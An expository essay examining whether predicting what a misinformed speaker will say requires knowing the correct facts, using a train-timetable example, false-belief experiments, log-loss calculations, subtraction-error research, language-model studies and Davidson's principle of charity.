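# Whether Predicting a Misinformed Speaker Requires Representing the Correct Facts

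## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

People often have to predict what someone else will say, and fairly often that person is wrong about the subject. Suppose Ann is taking a train to the coast on Saturday. She looked it up in last year's timetable, which lists a 9:10 departure, but the train now leaves at 9:40. If a friend asks her when it leaves, she will sincerely answer "9:10". Does someone need to know that the train leaves at 9:40 to predict that answer?

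Developmental psychologists encountered this question while studying how children come to understand other minds, and philosophers encountered it while asking how anyone interprets a speaker. It has recently become a practical question in artificial intelligence because language models, the systems behind chat assistants, learn by predicting text written by many people, some of whom were misinformed.

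A predictor is anyone or anything that assigns probabilities to a speaker's next words. A misinformed speaker sincerely believes something false and speaks from that belief, as Ann does when she says the train leaves at 9:10. The missed fact is the truth about the point she has wrong, which is that the train leaves at 9:40. A predictor of Ann's answer will normally have many other facts right, such as what a timetable is, what "9:10" means, and that people tend to answer a question about a time with a time. Nobody disputes that these facts help, so the question is whether the predictor must also represent the missed fact.

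When people talk about "understanding" Ann, they usually don't distinguish between three tasks. The first is to predict her words, which means giving a high probability to "9:10" as her answer. The second is to attribute to her the belief that the train leaves at 9:10. The third is to judge that belief false. A colleague who has heard Ann give the time to three people can predict what she will tell a fourth without considering what she believes; for all he knows, she is reading it off a card. Her brother, who trusts his own copy of the same old timetable, attributes the belief to her but doesn't judge it false, because he believes it too.

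Only judging the belief false obviously requires a view of the truth, and that view can be incomplete or mistaken. A passer-by who sees a notice on the platform that all Saturday times have changed has good reason to think Ann is wrong, even if he has no idea when the train leaves. A neighbour who is mistakenly sure that the train leaves at 9:25 concludes from this, correctly, that Ann's belief is false.

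The examples of the colleague and the brother do not settle whether prediction and attribution in general require representing the correct facts. One of them relied on Ann's earlier answers and the other on a document, and it is less clear what either could have used without them. Some philosophers also hold that a person can attribute an error to a speaker only if the two share many true beliefs. In that case, attribution would require representing some facts, though perhaps not the one the speaker has wrong.

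Psychologists use one term, theory of mind, for an ability that spans several such tasks. Leslie (1994) credits the term to David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who in 1978 applied it to predicting, explaining and interpreting what agents do in terms of their mental states. An argument about one of these tasks need not apply to another. For example, one has to mention the 9:40 to explain why Ann will spend half an hour on the platform, but it does not follow that one has to think of the 9:40 to predict what she will tell her friend on Friday.

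### What "requires" can mean

The word "requires" is also ambiguous. Read strictly, it means that no predictor could predict Ann's answer without representing the fact she missed. One counterexample would refute that claim, so a defence would have to cover every possible predictor, including one who has watched Ann for years.

A more modest claim is that a predictor needs the missed fact as evidence of what the speaker believes, since he can't observe her beliefs directly. Suppose he knows only that Ann looked up her train. People who look up a train usually get the time right, so the real departure time is some evidence of what she believes. The strength of that evidence can be calculated in bits. How much the predictor needs the fact depends on what other evidence he has. He needs it much less if he has seen Ann holding the old timetable.

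The remaining claim is about learning. A predictor might start with nothing and improve by training on vast numbers of utterances from all sorts of speakers. Most people who mention that train may well be right about it, so the predictor may learn 9:40 from them, whether or not it needs that time to predict what Ann will say. "Requires" then has the loose sense it has in "fluent French requires a year in France", meaning that this is how it usually happens, with exceptions.

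Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Someone may deny that every possible predictor needs the missed fact and still expect any large predictor that learns from data to acquire it. The real departure time might also be good evidence of what Ann thinks, even if some trained system never learned it and relied on other clues. A system that learns could also have acquired the fact from accurate speakers but not use it when the speaker is Ann.

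### Carrying information, representing, believing and knowing

What it takes to "have" a fact also needs spelling out, because the word covers relations of very different strength.

The weakest is carrying information. A state carries information about a fact when one could infer the fact from it with better than chance success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives two examples: the number of rings in a stump carries information about the tree's age, and smoke carries information about fire. Neither the stump nor the smoke has a mind. States can easily carry information in this sense, even about facts one wouldn't expect. If the railway moved every Saturday train exactly thirty minutes later, the colleague's expectation that Ann will say "9:10" would carry full information about the new time, since anyone who knew of the change could add half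 an hour and get 9:40. The colleague cannot do this because he has never heard of the change. So being able to extract the missed fact from a predictor's inner state would not by itself show that the predictor had the fact in any interesting sense.

Representing a fact is a stronger condition. A system represents a fact when it has an inner state that stands for how things are, that the system uses, and that can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, on which an organism represents P if it contains a subsystem whose function is to enter a certain state only if P holds, and the subsystem is in that state. His example is a marine bacterium with tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north tends downward, so the magnets guide the bacterium toward deep water, away from the oxygen near the surface,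 which is toxic to it. A mechanism can have this function and still fail to perform it. A strong bar magnet held over the water could make the same mechanism guide the bacterium up to the surface, where it would die. A tree stump can't be wrong in this way, because if the tree had grown two rings in one year, only the person who counted them would be mistaken.

Believing is the attitude people have when they regard something as true (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, *Belief*, 2025). Belief requires more than representation. Dretske did not attribute beliefs to his bacteria because he thought belief required an integrated set of representing systems, acquired in part by learning and ready to guide behaviour. He thought exactly how rich the set must be was a question of terminology. The content must also play the right part in the system's own thinking. Ann's neighbour, for example, represents "the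 train leaves at 9:10" as something that Ann thinks, without believing it.

Philosophers disagree about what to look for when deciding whether someone has a belief. Representationalists look for a stored content that is available for inference and planning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind are broadly sympathetic to this view. Dispositionalists look at what someone does and would do, such as whether she assents to the claim when she has no reason to hide her opinion, whether she would be surprised to find it false, and whether she relies on it in her plans. The encyclopedia gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, whatever is going on inside his head. Given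 a predictor of Ann's answer, a representationalist would look for 9:40 stored somewhere in it, while a dispositionalist would look at what it tells a traveller who asks, for his own trip, when to be at the station.

Knowing is stronger still, because it is factive, meaning that only true things can be known. Ann believes that her train leaves at 9:10, but she cannot know it, because the train does not leave then. Philosophers have long disagreed about what knowledge requires besides true belief, and the question becomes pressing when the possible knower is a machine.

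### The false-belief task

The false-belief task is a standard psychological test of whether someone understands that another person is mistaken. In its best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, another girl moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks a child who has been watching where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, but younger children usually say the box, where the marble is now. By about the age of four, according to Leslie's summary of the research, children attribute the false belief to Sally and use it to predict where she will look.

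Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the first such task in 1983. According to their abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. The four- to six-year-olds had forgotten where the object was at first in only about 20% of their errors, so forgetting does not explain most of the failures.

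The same abstract opens with a firm answer to one version of the question about Ann. Wimmer and Perner write that understanding another person's wrong belief takes "explicit representation of the wrongness of this person's belief" in relation to one's own knowledge. This is hard to deny as a claim about judging a belief false. But the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look, and "in the basket" would be just as correct from a child who had left the room with Sally and never saw the marble move. The experimenter lets the child see the move because otherwise a child who simply reports where they think the marble is would pass. Seeing the move is therefore necessary for the test to distinguish that child from one who considers what Sally believes, but this leaves open whether a child who passes uses knowledge of the move to reach the answer.

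In a continuation of Wimmer and Perner's stories, the mistaken character wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to deceive an opponent about it. Children who had predicted his search correctly also predicted, 85% of the time, that he would send the friend to the old place and the opponent to the new one. The object really is in the new place, so a mistaken liar may well end up telling the truth. What a person says depends on their aims as well as their beliefs, so the definition of a misinformed speaker includes sincerity.

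A closely related task asks about a photograph instead of a belief. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes this "false photograph" story, which Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally puts a ball in a brown basket and takes a Polaroid of it. Anne then moves the ball to a green box, and the child has to say, before seeing the picture, where the ball will be in it. The answer is again the basket. A child who answers correctly has predicted outdated content without attributing a belief to anyone, which is some evidence that prediction and attribution are separate tasks. But the photograph accurately records the moment when Sally took it, while Sally's belief about the marble is about the present and is false. Ann's timetable is likewise accurate for its own year, and the error arises when she reads it as this year's.

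### Language models, log loss and personas

A language model is a system trained to assign probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the opening "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A program can use such a model to generate text by picking a word according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

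Developers begin by pre-training the model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Jurafsky and Martin call that word the correct answer, meaning only that it comes next in the corpus. In a letter from Ann about her journey, the correct answer is "9:10".

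The penalty that training reduces is log loss, which the textbook calls cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that came next, it pays

loss = −log₂ *p* bits.

If Ann says "9:10", a predictor who was certain of that answer has a loss of 0 bits. The loss is 1 bit for a predictor who gave it a probability of one half, and 3 bits for one who gave it one eighth. A predictor who had the new timetable in mind, and put 0.9 on "9:40" and only 0.05 on "9:10", has a loss of about 4.3 bits. The formula does not include the real departure time.

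A predictor's average loss over many cases is lowest when its probabilities match how often people say each thing. Suppose that seven in ten passengers in Ann's position say "9:10" and three say "9:40". Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give an average loss of 0.88 bits, while more extreme probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.10. Facts about trains can lower a model's loss only by helping it predict what people write about trains.

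Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn from word prediction that the square root of 4 is 2 and that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. It can learn prejudices the same way, such as associating professors with men after seeing many sentences like "The professor said that he".

After pre-training, developers usually train the model further, first on instructions paired with suitable responses and then on human preferences between responses. Truth can also affect what the model learns at this stage. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes developers as reinforcing answers that are helpful, accurate and thoughtful. A finding about a chat assistant may therefore not hold for a model trained only to predict text, or vice versa.

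Marks and colleagues also claim that a strong predictive model "requires factual knowledge about the world", along with logical reasoning and much else. They argue that a model has to understand multi-digit multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. This is most plausible as a claim about what learners acquire in practice, since a system that had stored that one solution could copy it. The calculation in their example is also correct. A pupil who forgets to carry will write something different, and whether understanding multiplication helps to predict what she writes is the same question as the one about Ann.

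Marks and colleagues use the word persona for a character that a model learns to simulate, such as a real author, a figure in a story, a participant in a web forum, or the helpful assistant of a chat program. In their sample story, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been after the same post for months. To write the story, they say, the model has to keep track of what each of them believes and wants. They speak freely of Linda's beliefs but are much more wary of ascribing beliefs to the model that writes her. The distinction matters when the character is wrong. A model that continues Ann's letter with "9:10" has expressed Ann's belief, but whether anything inside the model represents 9:40 is a separate question. Researchers have begun to study this. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026),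 for example, examines models that play figures such as Aristotle and Darwin.

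## When the facts help to predict a mistaken person's words

The real departure time can influence what Ann tells her friend, but only through a series of steps. The railway sets a time and prints it in a timetable. Ann reads a timetable, comes to believe what it lists, and answers her friend from that belief. In letters, the chain is

W → E → B → U

where W is the relevant state of the world, E is the evidence that reaches the speaker, B is the belief the speaker forms from it, and U is the utterance. When Ann looks at last year's timetable, the chain breaks at its first arrow, because nothing about the new time reaches her.

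Researchers who build computer models of how people understand one another use much the same chain. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a version that Baker and colleagues published in 2017, in which an agent perceives part of the world, combines this with prior knowledge to form beliefs, and plans its actions from those beliefs. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) expresses the steps as probabilities for a player who searches a maze for keys hidden in boxes. The player's belief at each moment depends on the actual state of the maze and the player's belief a moment earlier. The next move depends on the current belief and the player's goal. The formula for the move does not include the actual state of the maze, so a player convinced that the key is in box 3 will tend to head for box 3 even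 if the key is in box 1.

### Screening off

Philosophers and statisticians call this relation screening off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* attributes the term to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Glymour, Spirtes and Scheines (1991), in *Causal inference*, define it for a chain: if A causes C only through B, then A and C are statistically independent conditional on B. For a speaker, this means

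P(U | B, W) = P(U | B).

The left side is the probability of the words given both the belief and the facts, and the right side is their probability given the belief alone. Someone who already knows that Ann thinks the train leaves at 9:10 can't predict her words any better after learning that it leaves at 9:40. This refutes the strictest claim in the debate, that no predictor could do without the missed fact, because anyone Ann tells about her belief can predict her words without knowing when the train actually leaves.

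The equation holds only if the facts affect the speaker's words entirely through the speaker's belief. Suppose Ann forwards the railway's automatic message about her journey without reading it. She still believes the time is 9:10, but the text she sends contains 9:40. Knowing the new time would help someone predict her text, even if they already knew exactly what she believes. The definition of a misinformed speaker excludes such cases because Ann is not speaking from her belief.

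B also has to include everything else in Ann's mind that affects her answer. If she has heard a rumour that some Saturday trains have changed, she may say "9:10, but you'd better check". A predictor who has noted only that she believes the time is 9:10 will miss the second half. Knowing that the timetable has changed would still help him, because a real change makes it more likely that she has heard something.

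Most predictors don't know what the speaker believes and have to work it out. They can do so by considering each way the world might be, the beliefs that each would probably have produced, and the words that each belief would lead to:

P(U) = Σ<sub>W</sub> P(W) Σ<sub>B</sub> P(B | W) P(U | B).

P(B | W) already averages over what the speaker might have seen, so the evidence E does not appear here. A predictor who knows the facts can drop the outer sum and keep a single W. Knowing the facts helps only by changing the weights on the possible beliefs, and does not change the last term, the probability of the words given a belief.

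### Ann's answer in numbers

Suppose two people are trying to predict Ann's answer. Both know that last year's timetable lists 9:10 and that the railway has since moved the train to one of eight equally likely times, every five minutes from 9:15 to 9:50. Both correctly put the chance that Ann has seen the new timetable at 30%. She will give the time listed in whichever timetable she saw. The two predictors differ only in that one of them knows the new time is 9:40.

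The one who knows gives 0.7 to "9:10" and 0.3 to "9:40". His log loss is 0.51 bits if Ann says "9:10" and 1.74 bits if she says "9:40", so his expected loss is

0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.88 bits.

The other predictor also gives 0.7 to "9:10", but she has to spread the remaining 0.3 over eight times, which leaves 0.0375 for each. If Ann says "9:40", she loses 4.74 bits. Her expected loss is

0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 4.74 = 1.78 bits.

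The gap is 0.9 bits, or 0.3 × 3, since it takes 3 bits to pick out one of eight equally likely times. All of it comes from the occasions when Ann has seen the new timetable and is right, because the two predictors give her words the same probability when she is wrong.

If the chance that she saw the new timetable changes, the gap changes in proportion:

| Chance that Ann saw the new timetable | Expected loss, knowing the new time | Expected loss, not knowing it | Gap |
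|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 1.78 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

So knowing the correct fact helps the predictor in proportion to the chance that the speaker has it right. The predictor has to choose his probabilities before he knows whether Ann is misinformed, and knowing the new time lets him give some probability to what she would say if she isn't. Once he is certain that she saw only the old timetable, knowing the new time no longer helps him predict her words.

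Knowing the correct time can also make predictions worse if the predictor ignores which timetable Ann might have read. If there is a 30% chance that she saw the new one, a predictor who puts 0.95 on "9:40", because the train leaves then, and 0.05 on "9:10" has an expected loss of about 3.05 bits. The predictor who didn't know the new time but considered which timetable Ann might have read had an expected loss of 1.78 bits.

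A listener can also learn an average of 0.9 bits about the train's departure time from Ann's answer. If she says "9:40", a listener who was undecided between the eight times learns the right one and gains 3 bits. If she says "9:10", he learns that she used the old timetable and still has eight candidates. His average gain is therefore 0.3 × 3 bits, exactly as much as someone predicting her answer gains from knowing the departure time. If a speaker's words are certain to be independent of a fact, no one can learn the fact from the words or use it to predict them.

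### Stale copies, faulty procedures and offsets

Ann would say "9:10" whether the railway had moved the train to 9:15 or to 9:50, because her mistake does not depend on the new time. She is repeating something that used to be true, so a predictor who knows she relied on the old source needs only that source to predict her answer. Many errors are of this kind, such as those made by drivers who follow outdated maps or former colleagues who rely on their memory of who runs which department.

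Other errors come from a faulty procedure. A pupil might always subtract the smaller digit in a column from the larger, whichever is on top. Given 52 − 17, the pupil takes 2 from 7 to get 5, takes 1 from 5 to get 4, and writes 45. A teacher who knows the pupil's rule can follow the same steps and predict 45 without working out the correct answer, 35.

In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn called precisely defined errors of this sort bugs. Their group had used diagnostic programs to analyse the subtraction work of thousands of pupils, and they attributed a bug to a pupil only if it generated the pupil's answers to an entire test. They wrote that attributing a bug means predicting both which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. Even predicting which problems the pupil will get wrong doesn't require the right answers. A pupil who subtracts the smaller digit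 from the larger in each column gets a problem wrong whenever a column has its larger digit at the bottom. A teacher can see that 52 − 17 has such a column without solving the problem. The problem 58 − 17 has no such column, so the pupil correctly writes 41.

Knowing how to subtract properly is more useful when the teacher doesn't yet know which bug a pupil has. Brown and VanLehn found that nearly all systematic errors were minor variations on the correct procedure, and they tried to derive the errors from it. They deleted a piece of the procedure and followed what was left until it reached an impasse, such as having to take one away from a zero. They then applied the kinds of improvised repairs that a pupil might try in order to carry on. They aimed to predict bugs in skills that nobody had analysed yet, and did not claim that pupils had once known the correct procedure and then forgotten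 part of it. In the chain, the correct procedure is evidence about a hidden B, just as the new timetable is evidence about what Ann believes.

But many pupils do not follow one fixed rule. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs of this type had failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. If a pupil borrows properly one time in five and otherwise takes the smaller digit from the larger, a predictor needs both 45 and 35. As before, how useful it is to work out 35 depends on how often the pupil gives that answer.

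Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) built *MalruleLib*, a software library that represents 101 errors documented in research on mathematics teaching as small programs. Each program has separate files for the correct method and the faulty one, and the second file produces the wrong answer step by step. The researchers used the library to test nine language models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They showed each model one wrong answer by an imaginary pupil and asked what the pupil would answer to another problem.

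On average, the models solved 65.7% of the problems correctly. They predicted 56.1% of the pupil's wrong answers when the new problem had the same form as the example, but only 40.5% when it had a different form. Being able to solve a problem was therefore not sufficient for predicting the pupil's wrong answer. It may not have been necessary either, since gpt-oss-120b solved 65.0% of the problems but predicted 77.1% of the wrong answers to problems of the same form. Unless the two sets of problems differed greatly in difficulty, it must have predicted some wrong answers to problems that it couldn't solve.

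The harder version of the test shows which parts of the correct solution a predictor still needs. In one example, a pupil asked to evaluate √(x² + 25) at x = 8 adds 8 and 5 and answers 13. The model must then predict what this pupil will give as the straight-line distance covered by a walk of eight blocks east and three blocks north. To reach the expected answer of 11, the model must recognise, as a competent pupil would, that the walk calls for √(8² + 3²), and then repeat the pupil's mistake by adding 8 and 3. It does not need the true distance of about 8.54 blocks.

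A model that has the correct answer may fail to keep it out of a mistaken speaker's words. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied conversations in which teachers practised on pupils played by language models, including a third-grader with a set misconception about subtraction with borrowing. Human annotators marked the replies that did not fit the assigned pupil, and in the subtraction task 66.9% of these violations consisted of knowledge or methods the pupil was not supposed to have. The researchers had selected only conversations with at least one violation, so the figure is a share of violations, not an overall failure rate. The models were also chat assistants, which developers train to give correct and helpful answers, so they were in the same position as the predictor who puts 0.95 on "9:40".

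The researchers also retested the models on the teachers' questions that had triggered such leaks. The model used in the original subtraction conversations leaked again on 61.7% of the questions when they were asked on their own, and on 70% to 90% when the earlier conversation was included. More capable models generally leaked less, so having more knowledge does not in general make it harder to play someone who lacks it.

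The remaining type of error is an offset from the truth. Ben's watch is ten minutes fast and he hasn't noticed, so at 3:00 he will tell anyone who asks that it is 3:10. Suppose a predictor knows this about the watch, but knows only that the time is between three and four, with all sixty minutes equally likely. The predictor's expected loss is 5.9 bits. Learning the exact time reduces it to zero, even though Ben's answer is certain to be wrong.

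The rule drawn from Ann's case therefore needs a qualification. A fact helps to predict someone's words to the extent that their belief depends on it. Beliefs that depend on a fact are most commonly correct, but a mistaken belief can depend on it too. Ben's belief about the time is always off by the same ten minutes, so it changes as the real time does.

Even here, the predictor does not need to know the correct time if he can see Ben's watch. He reads 3:10 off the dial and expects Ben to say it. As with the imagined railway that moved every Saturday train by exactly thirty minutes, one can work back from the prediction to the truth, but that would not show whether the predictor added ten minutes to 3:00 or just read the watch.

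The first predictor needs the real time because his information about Ben describes the error relative to the truth. He can't use "ten minutes fast" without knowing the time. Similarly, a teacher who hears that a pupil got every question wrong on a true-or-false test can work out all the pupil's answers if she has the answer key, but can't predict any of them without it. This sort of information helps less when more answers are possible. If a predictor knows only that a stranger is wrong about which of eight times is correct, learning the correct time rules out one of the eight and reduces the predictor's uncertainty by only 0.19 bits.

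### When reality intrudes later

Screening off applies to a belief at a particular moment, and beliefs change when people discover the facts. Suppose a mother bakes cookies and leaves them in the kitchen. Her children say they want some, unaware that their father has eaten them all. In the hallway, their words depend on their belief that the cookies are still there. Once they walk into the kitchen and see the empty plate, that belief changes, so knowing that the cookies are gone helps to predict what they say next.

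With B₁ for what the children believe in the hallway, U₁ for what they say there and U₂ for what they say in the kitchen, the two cases come apart:

P(U₁ | B₁, W) = P(U₁ | B₁), but P(U₂ | B₁, W) ≠ P(U₂ | B₁).

A predictor who knows the children's minds perfectly but shares their error will predict their words well in the hallway and badly in the kitchen. If he thought there was one chance in eight of an empty plate, and an empty plate is certain to make them ask where the cookies went, he loses 3 bits on that question. A predictor who knows what their father did loses none. Knowing the fact helps here because the children are about to discover it.

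The maze model of Ying and colleagues includes this feedback, because each new belief depends partly on the actual state of the maze. In one example, the player goes to box 3, finds it empty, walks past box 2 and heads for box 1. An observer who knew from the start that box 3 was empty could have predicted that the player would have to change course. The observer in the model does not know where the keys are, and infers the contents of the boxes, the player's goal and the player's beliefs together from the player's actions.

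The contrast between the hallway and the kitchen also appears in tests of language models. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reuses a story from an earlier study by Michal Kosinski. Sam finds a bag labelled "chocolate" but filled with popcorn. She reads the label and can't see inside. Kosinski had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, and it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. When the story had Sam open the bag and look inside, the model gave "popcorn" 100%. The bag's actual contents determined the continuation only after Sam had seen them.

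In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue on similar grounds that a strong text predictor has to model both writers and the world. They compare it to a system that forecasts what a camera will show. The wall the camera is mounted on never appears in the picture, but any part of the world could affect the camera later, so a good forecaster needs some model of what lies outside the frame. What people write also depends heavily on their surroundings, and Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a model could capture a writer without representing those surroundings. They expect a model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in detail and distant or causally unconnected things more roughly, because adding detail about those things improves predictions less and less.

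This fits Ann's case if her surroundings include what she will soon encounter. The new departure time, 9:40, has no effect on what she writes on Friday. On Saturday morning she stands on an empty platform at 9:10, and her next message will be about the half hour she has to wait. A model that ignores the new time can still predict her Friday letter, but it will predict her Saturday messages less accurately.

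The argument is weaker for errors that are never corrected. Someone who is wrong about the height of a mountain on another continent may repeat the same figure for life, and knowing the real height won't help predict what they say about it. The argument also doesn't establish where the predictor has to get the fact. In the story about the cookies, the text mentions what the father did, and a reader only has to remember it for a few lines. None of Ann's letters before Saturday mentions the new timetable, so a predictor would already have to know about it. Whether storing such facts is worthwhile for a system trained on many authors is a separate question.

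Timothy Williamson, in a passage that McGlynn (2008) quotes, considers a related case in which the belief is true. A burglar ransacks a house all night in search of a diamond. Williamson argues that the burglar is more likely to search all night if he knows that there is a diamond in the house than if he merely has a true belief that there is. A burglar who believes it only because he wrongly thinks that the diamond is under the bed may give up after looking there. If Williamson is right, the belief that there is a diamond in the house does not screen off everything else that bears on the burglar's behaviour, including what he tells an accomplice later that night.

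But this doesn't mean a predictor has to decide whether the burglar knows. It would be enough to know the rest of what he believes, especially about the bed, together with what is actually under it. His beliefs are enough to predict where he looks first, but what he does after that depends partly on what he finds.

### Facts about the speaker and background facts

A predictor who doesn't need the fact the speaker missed must still be right about other things, especially the speaker. In Ann's case, the predictor who knew neither the new time nor which timetable Ann had read expected to lose 1.78 bits. Learning that the train leaves at 9:40 reduces this to 0.88. If she instead learns which timetable Ann read, but not the new time, she loses nothing in the 70% of cases where it was the old one and 3 bits in the rest, or 0.90 on average. The two facts are therefore almost equally useful. If the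 chance that Ann saw the new timetable were only 10%, the fact about Ann would be more useful, reducing the expected loss by 0.47 bits, compared with 0.30 for the train time.

Ullman's changes to the popcorn story show that a predictor can have the correct fact and still mispredict the speaker. The bag always contained popcorn and the label always said "chocolate", but Ullman changed what Sam could have learnt. In one version the bag was transparent, in another Sam could not read, in a third a friend she believed had told her to ignore the label, and in a fourth she had filled the bag and written the label herself. GPT-3.5 still gave a probability of between 87% and 98% that Sam believed the bag contained chocolate, although when the bag was transparent, its completion of a sentence about what she loved eating leaned towards popcorn. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box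 while John is out, and both later come back into the room. The model gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket.

All of these stories state where the popcorn or the cat really is, so the model's errors did not come from lacking the fact the character missed. The errors concern the step from W to B, meaning what the character saw, read or did. GPT-3.5 is long out of date. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the later GPT-4 solved about as many newly written false-belief tasks as six-year-old children did, but that models sometimes fail reworded versions of such tasks.

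Background facts are truths that the predictor and the speaker normally share. To predict 45 as the pupil's answer, a teacher has to know that 7 − 2 is 5 and that 5 − 1 is 4. The pupil knows these facts too, and would give a different answer if wrong about them. To predict that Ann will say "9:10", one has to know the time listed in the old timetable. A predictor who misremembers it as 9:20 will get Ann's answer wrong, however much he knows about the new timetable.

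Whether a fact is missed or background depends on the speaker. That 7 − 2 is 5 is a background fact for this pupil but a missed fact for a younger one who thinks the answer is 4. Somebody could be wrong about any single fact, and a predictor who knows what that person believes can do without that fact. It is less obvious that a predictor could do without all the facts at once, because if a speaker shared none of them, there would be little evidence that her words were about trains or numbers at all.

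## Whether error can be attributed without shared truths

In 1959 the philosopher Neil Wilson used an example to show how much a listener relies on what a speaker gets right. A man named Charles says that someone he calls "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction) and was married to Boadicea. Wilson proposed that Charles means whoever makes the most of these five statements true. He called this the principle of charity, and philosophers now use the name for the wider rule that an interpreter should assign meanings that make most of a speaker's beliefs true.

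Three men are worth checking: Julius Caesar; his heir Augustus, who was also called Caesar; and Prasutagus, the British king who was Boadicea's actual husband.

| Charles's statement | Julius Caesar | Augustus | Prasutagus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquered Gaul | true | false | false |
| Crossed the Rubicon | true | perhaps | false |
| Murdered on the Ides of March | true | false | false |
| Addicted to the ablative absolute | true | perhaps | false |
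| Married to Boadicea | false | false | true |
| Number true | 4 | at most 2 | 1 |

Julius Caesar fits more of Charles's statements than Prasutagus does, so Charles is talking about Caesar and is wrong about his marriage. But the marriage counts as an error only because the other four statements fit Caesar. If Charles had mentioned only the marriage, Prasutagus would have been the better fit, and a listener would have concluded that Charles had an odd name for the king and was right about his wife. If Charles had added only that Caesar conquered Gaul, each man would have fit one statement.

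The listener can tell that Charles is wrong without knowing whom Julius Caesar married, as long as she knows that Boadicea led her revolt about a century after Caesar died. A listener who shares Charles's mistake will count all five of Charles's beliefs as true of Julius Caesar. She won't notice any error, but she will correctly identify the man Charles means and what Charles believes about him.

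### Radical interpretation

Wilson's listener already understands everything Charles says except one name. Donald Davidson, who developed the principle of charity furthest, asked how someone could understand a speaker without already knowing any of the speaker's language or beliefs. He called this radical interpretation. In one of his examples, a man named Kurt says "Es regnet", and an interpreter who knows no German must work out what he means.

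In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) lets the interpreter start with which sentences Kurt holds true and in what circumstances. She may be able to tell that Kurt accepts "Es regnet" as true without knowing what it means. She can't start with the meanings of his words, and she can't start with his beliefs either, because she would have to understand his words to find out most of what he believes.

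Whether Kurt accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what he believes. Davidson calls his acceptance "the vector of two forces". The interpreter is like someone who knows the sum of two numbers and has to find both, so she needs to assume something about one to work out the other.

She therefore assumes that Kurt is mostly right about what is going on around him. Over some weeks she notices that he accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby and rejects it when it is dry. Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig describe her next step as an inference from one kind of statement to another:

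Other things being equal, Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at a time if and only if it is raining near him then.

"Es regnet", as Kurt uses it at a time, is true if and only if it is raining near him then.

The first statement describes when Kurt accepts the sentence, and the second gives its truth conditions. The second would not follow if Kurt were usually wrong about the weather, so the inference depends on charity.

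The interpreter then has to do this for the whole language. Kurt builds many sentences from a limited vocabulary, so the meaning she gives "regnet" must also work in "Es regnet nicht" and "Es regnet in Bremen". If a proposed meaning fits one sentence but makes nonsense of twenty others, she has to drop it.

The interpreter can find Kurt mistaken only once she has matched his sentences with her own in a systematic way. Until then, Davidson writes, "there are no mistakes to make". Suppose Kurt sees water from a gardener's hose running down the window and says "Es regnet". She could take the sentence to mean "water is running down the window", but that would fit badly with what he says outdoors. It is simpler to conclude that he is wrong, especially since anyone might have made the same mistake. Davidson's method explicitly allows for "explicable error".

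Davidson concludes that charity is unavoidable: "if we want to understand others, we must count them right in most matters". In "Thought and Talk" (1975) he makes the related claim that nobody can be wrong about a thing without also being right about it in countless other ways. Ann's mistaken belief is about a train because of its place among her other beliefs, such as that trains run on rails, stop at stations and leave at set times. If she believed none of these things, it would be hard to say what she was wrong about.

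The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence. Coherence means treating the speaker's beliefs as largely consistent with one another, and correspondence means treating them as largely true of the speaker's surroundings. Coherence helps a predictor even when the speaker is wrong. Someone who doesn't know when Ann's train leaves, but knows she believes it leaves at 9:10, can still expect her to say that she must be at the station by nine.

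### How much agreement, and with whom

Davidson's argument supports the need for shared background truths, but not the need to know the fact the speaker missed. It requires an interpreter of Ann to agree with her about a great deal, including what trains are, which day Saturday is and how clocks work, but not to know that her train leaves at 9:40. The need for broad agreement doesn't imply that they must share any particular truth, just as a jury needs twelve members but no particular person has to be one of them.

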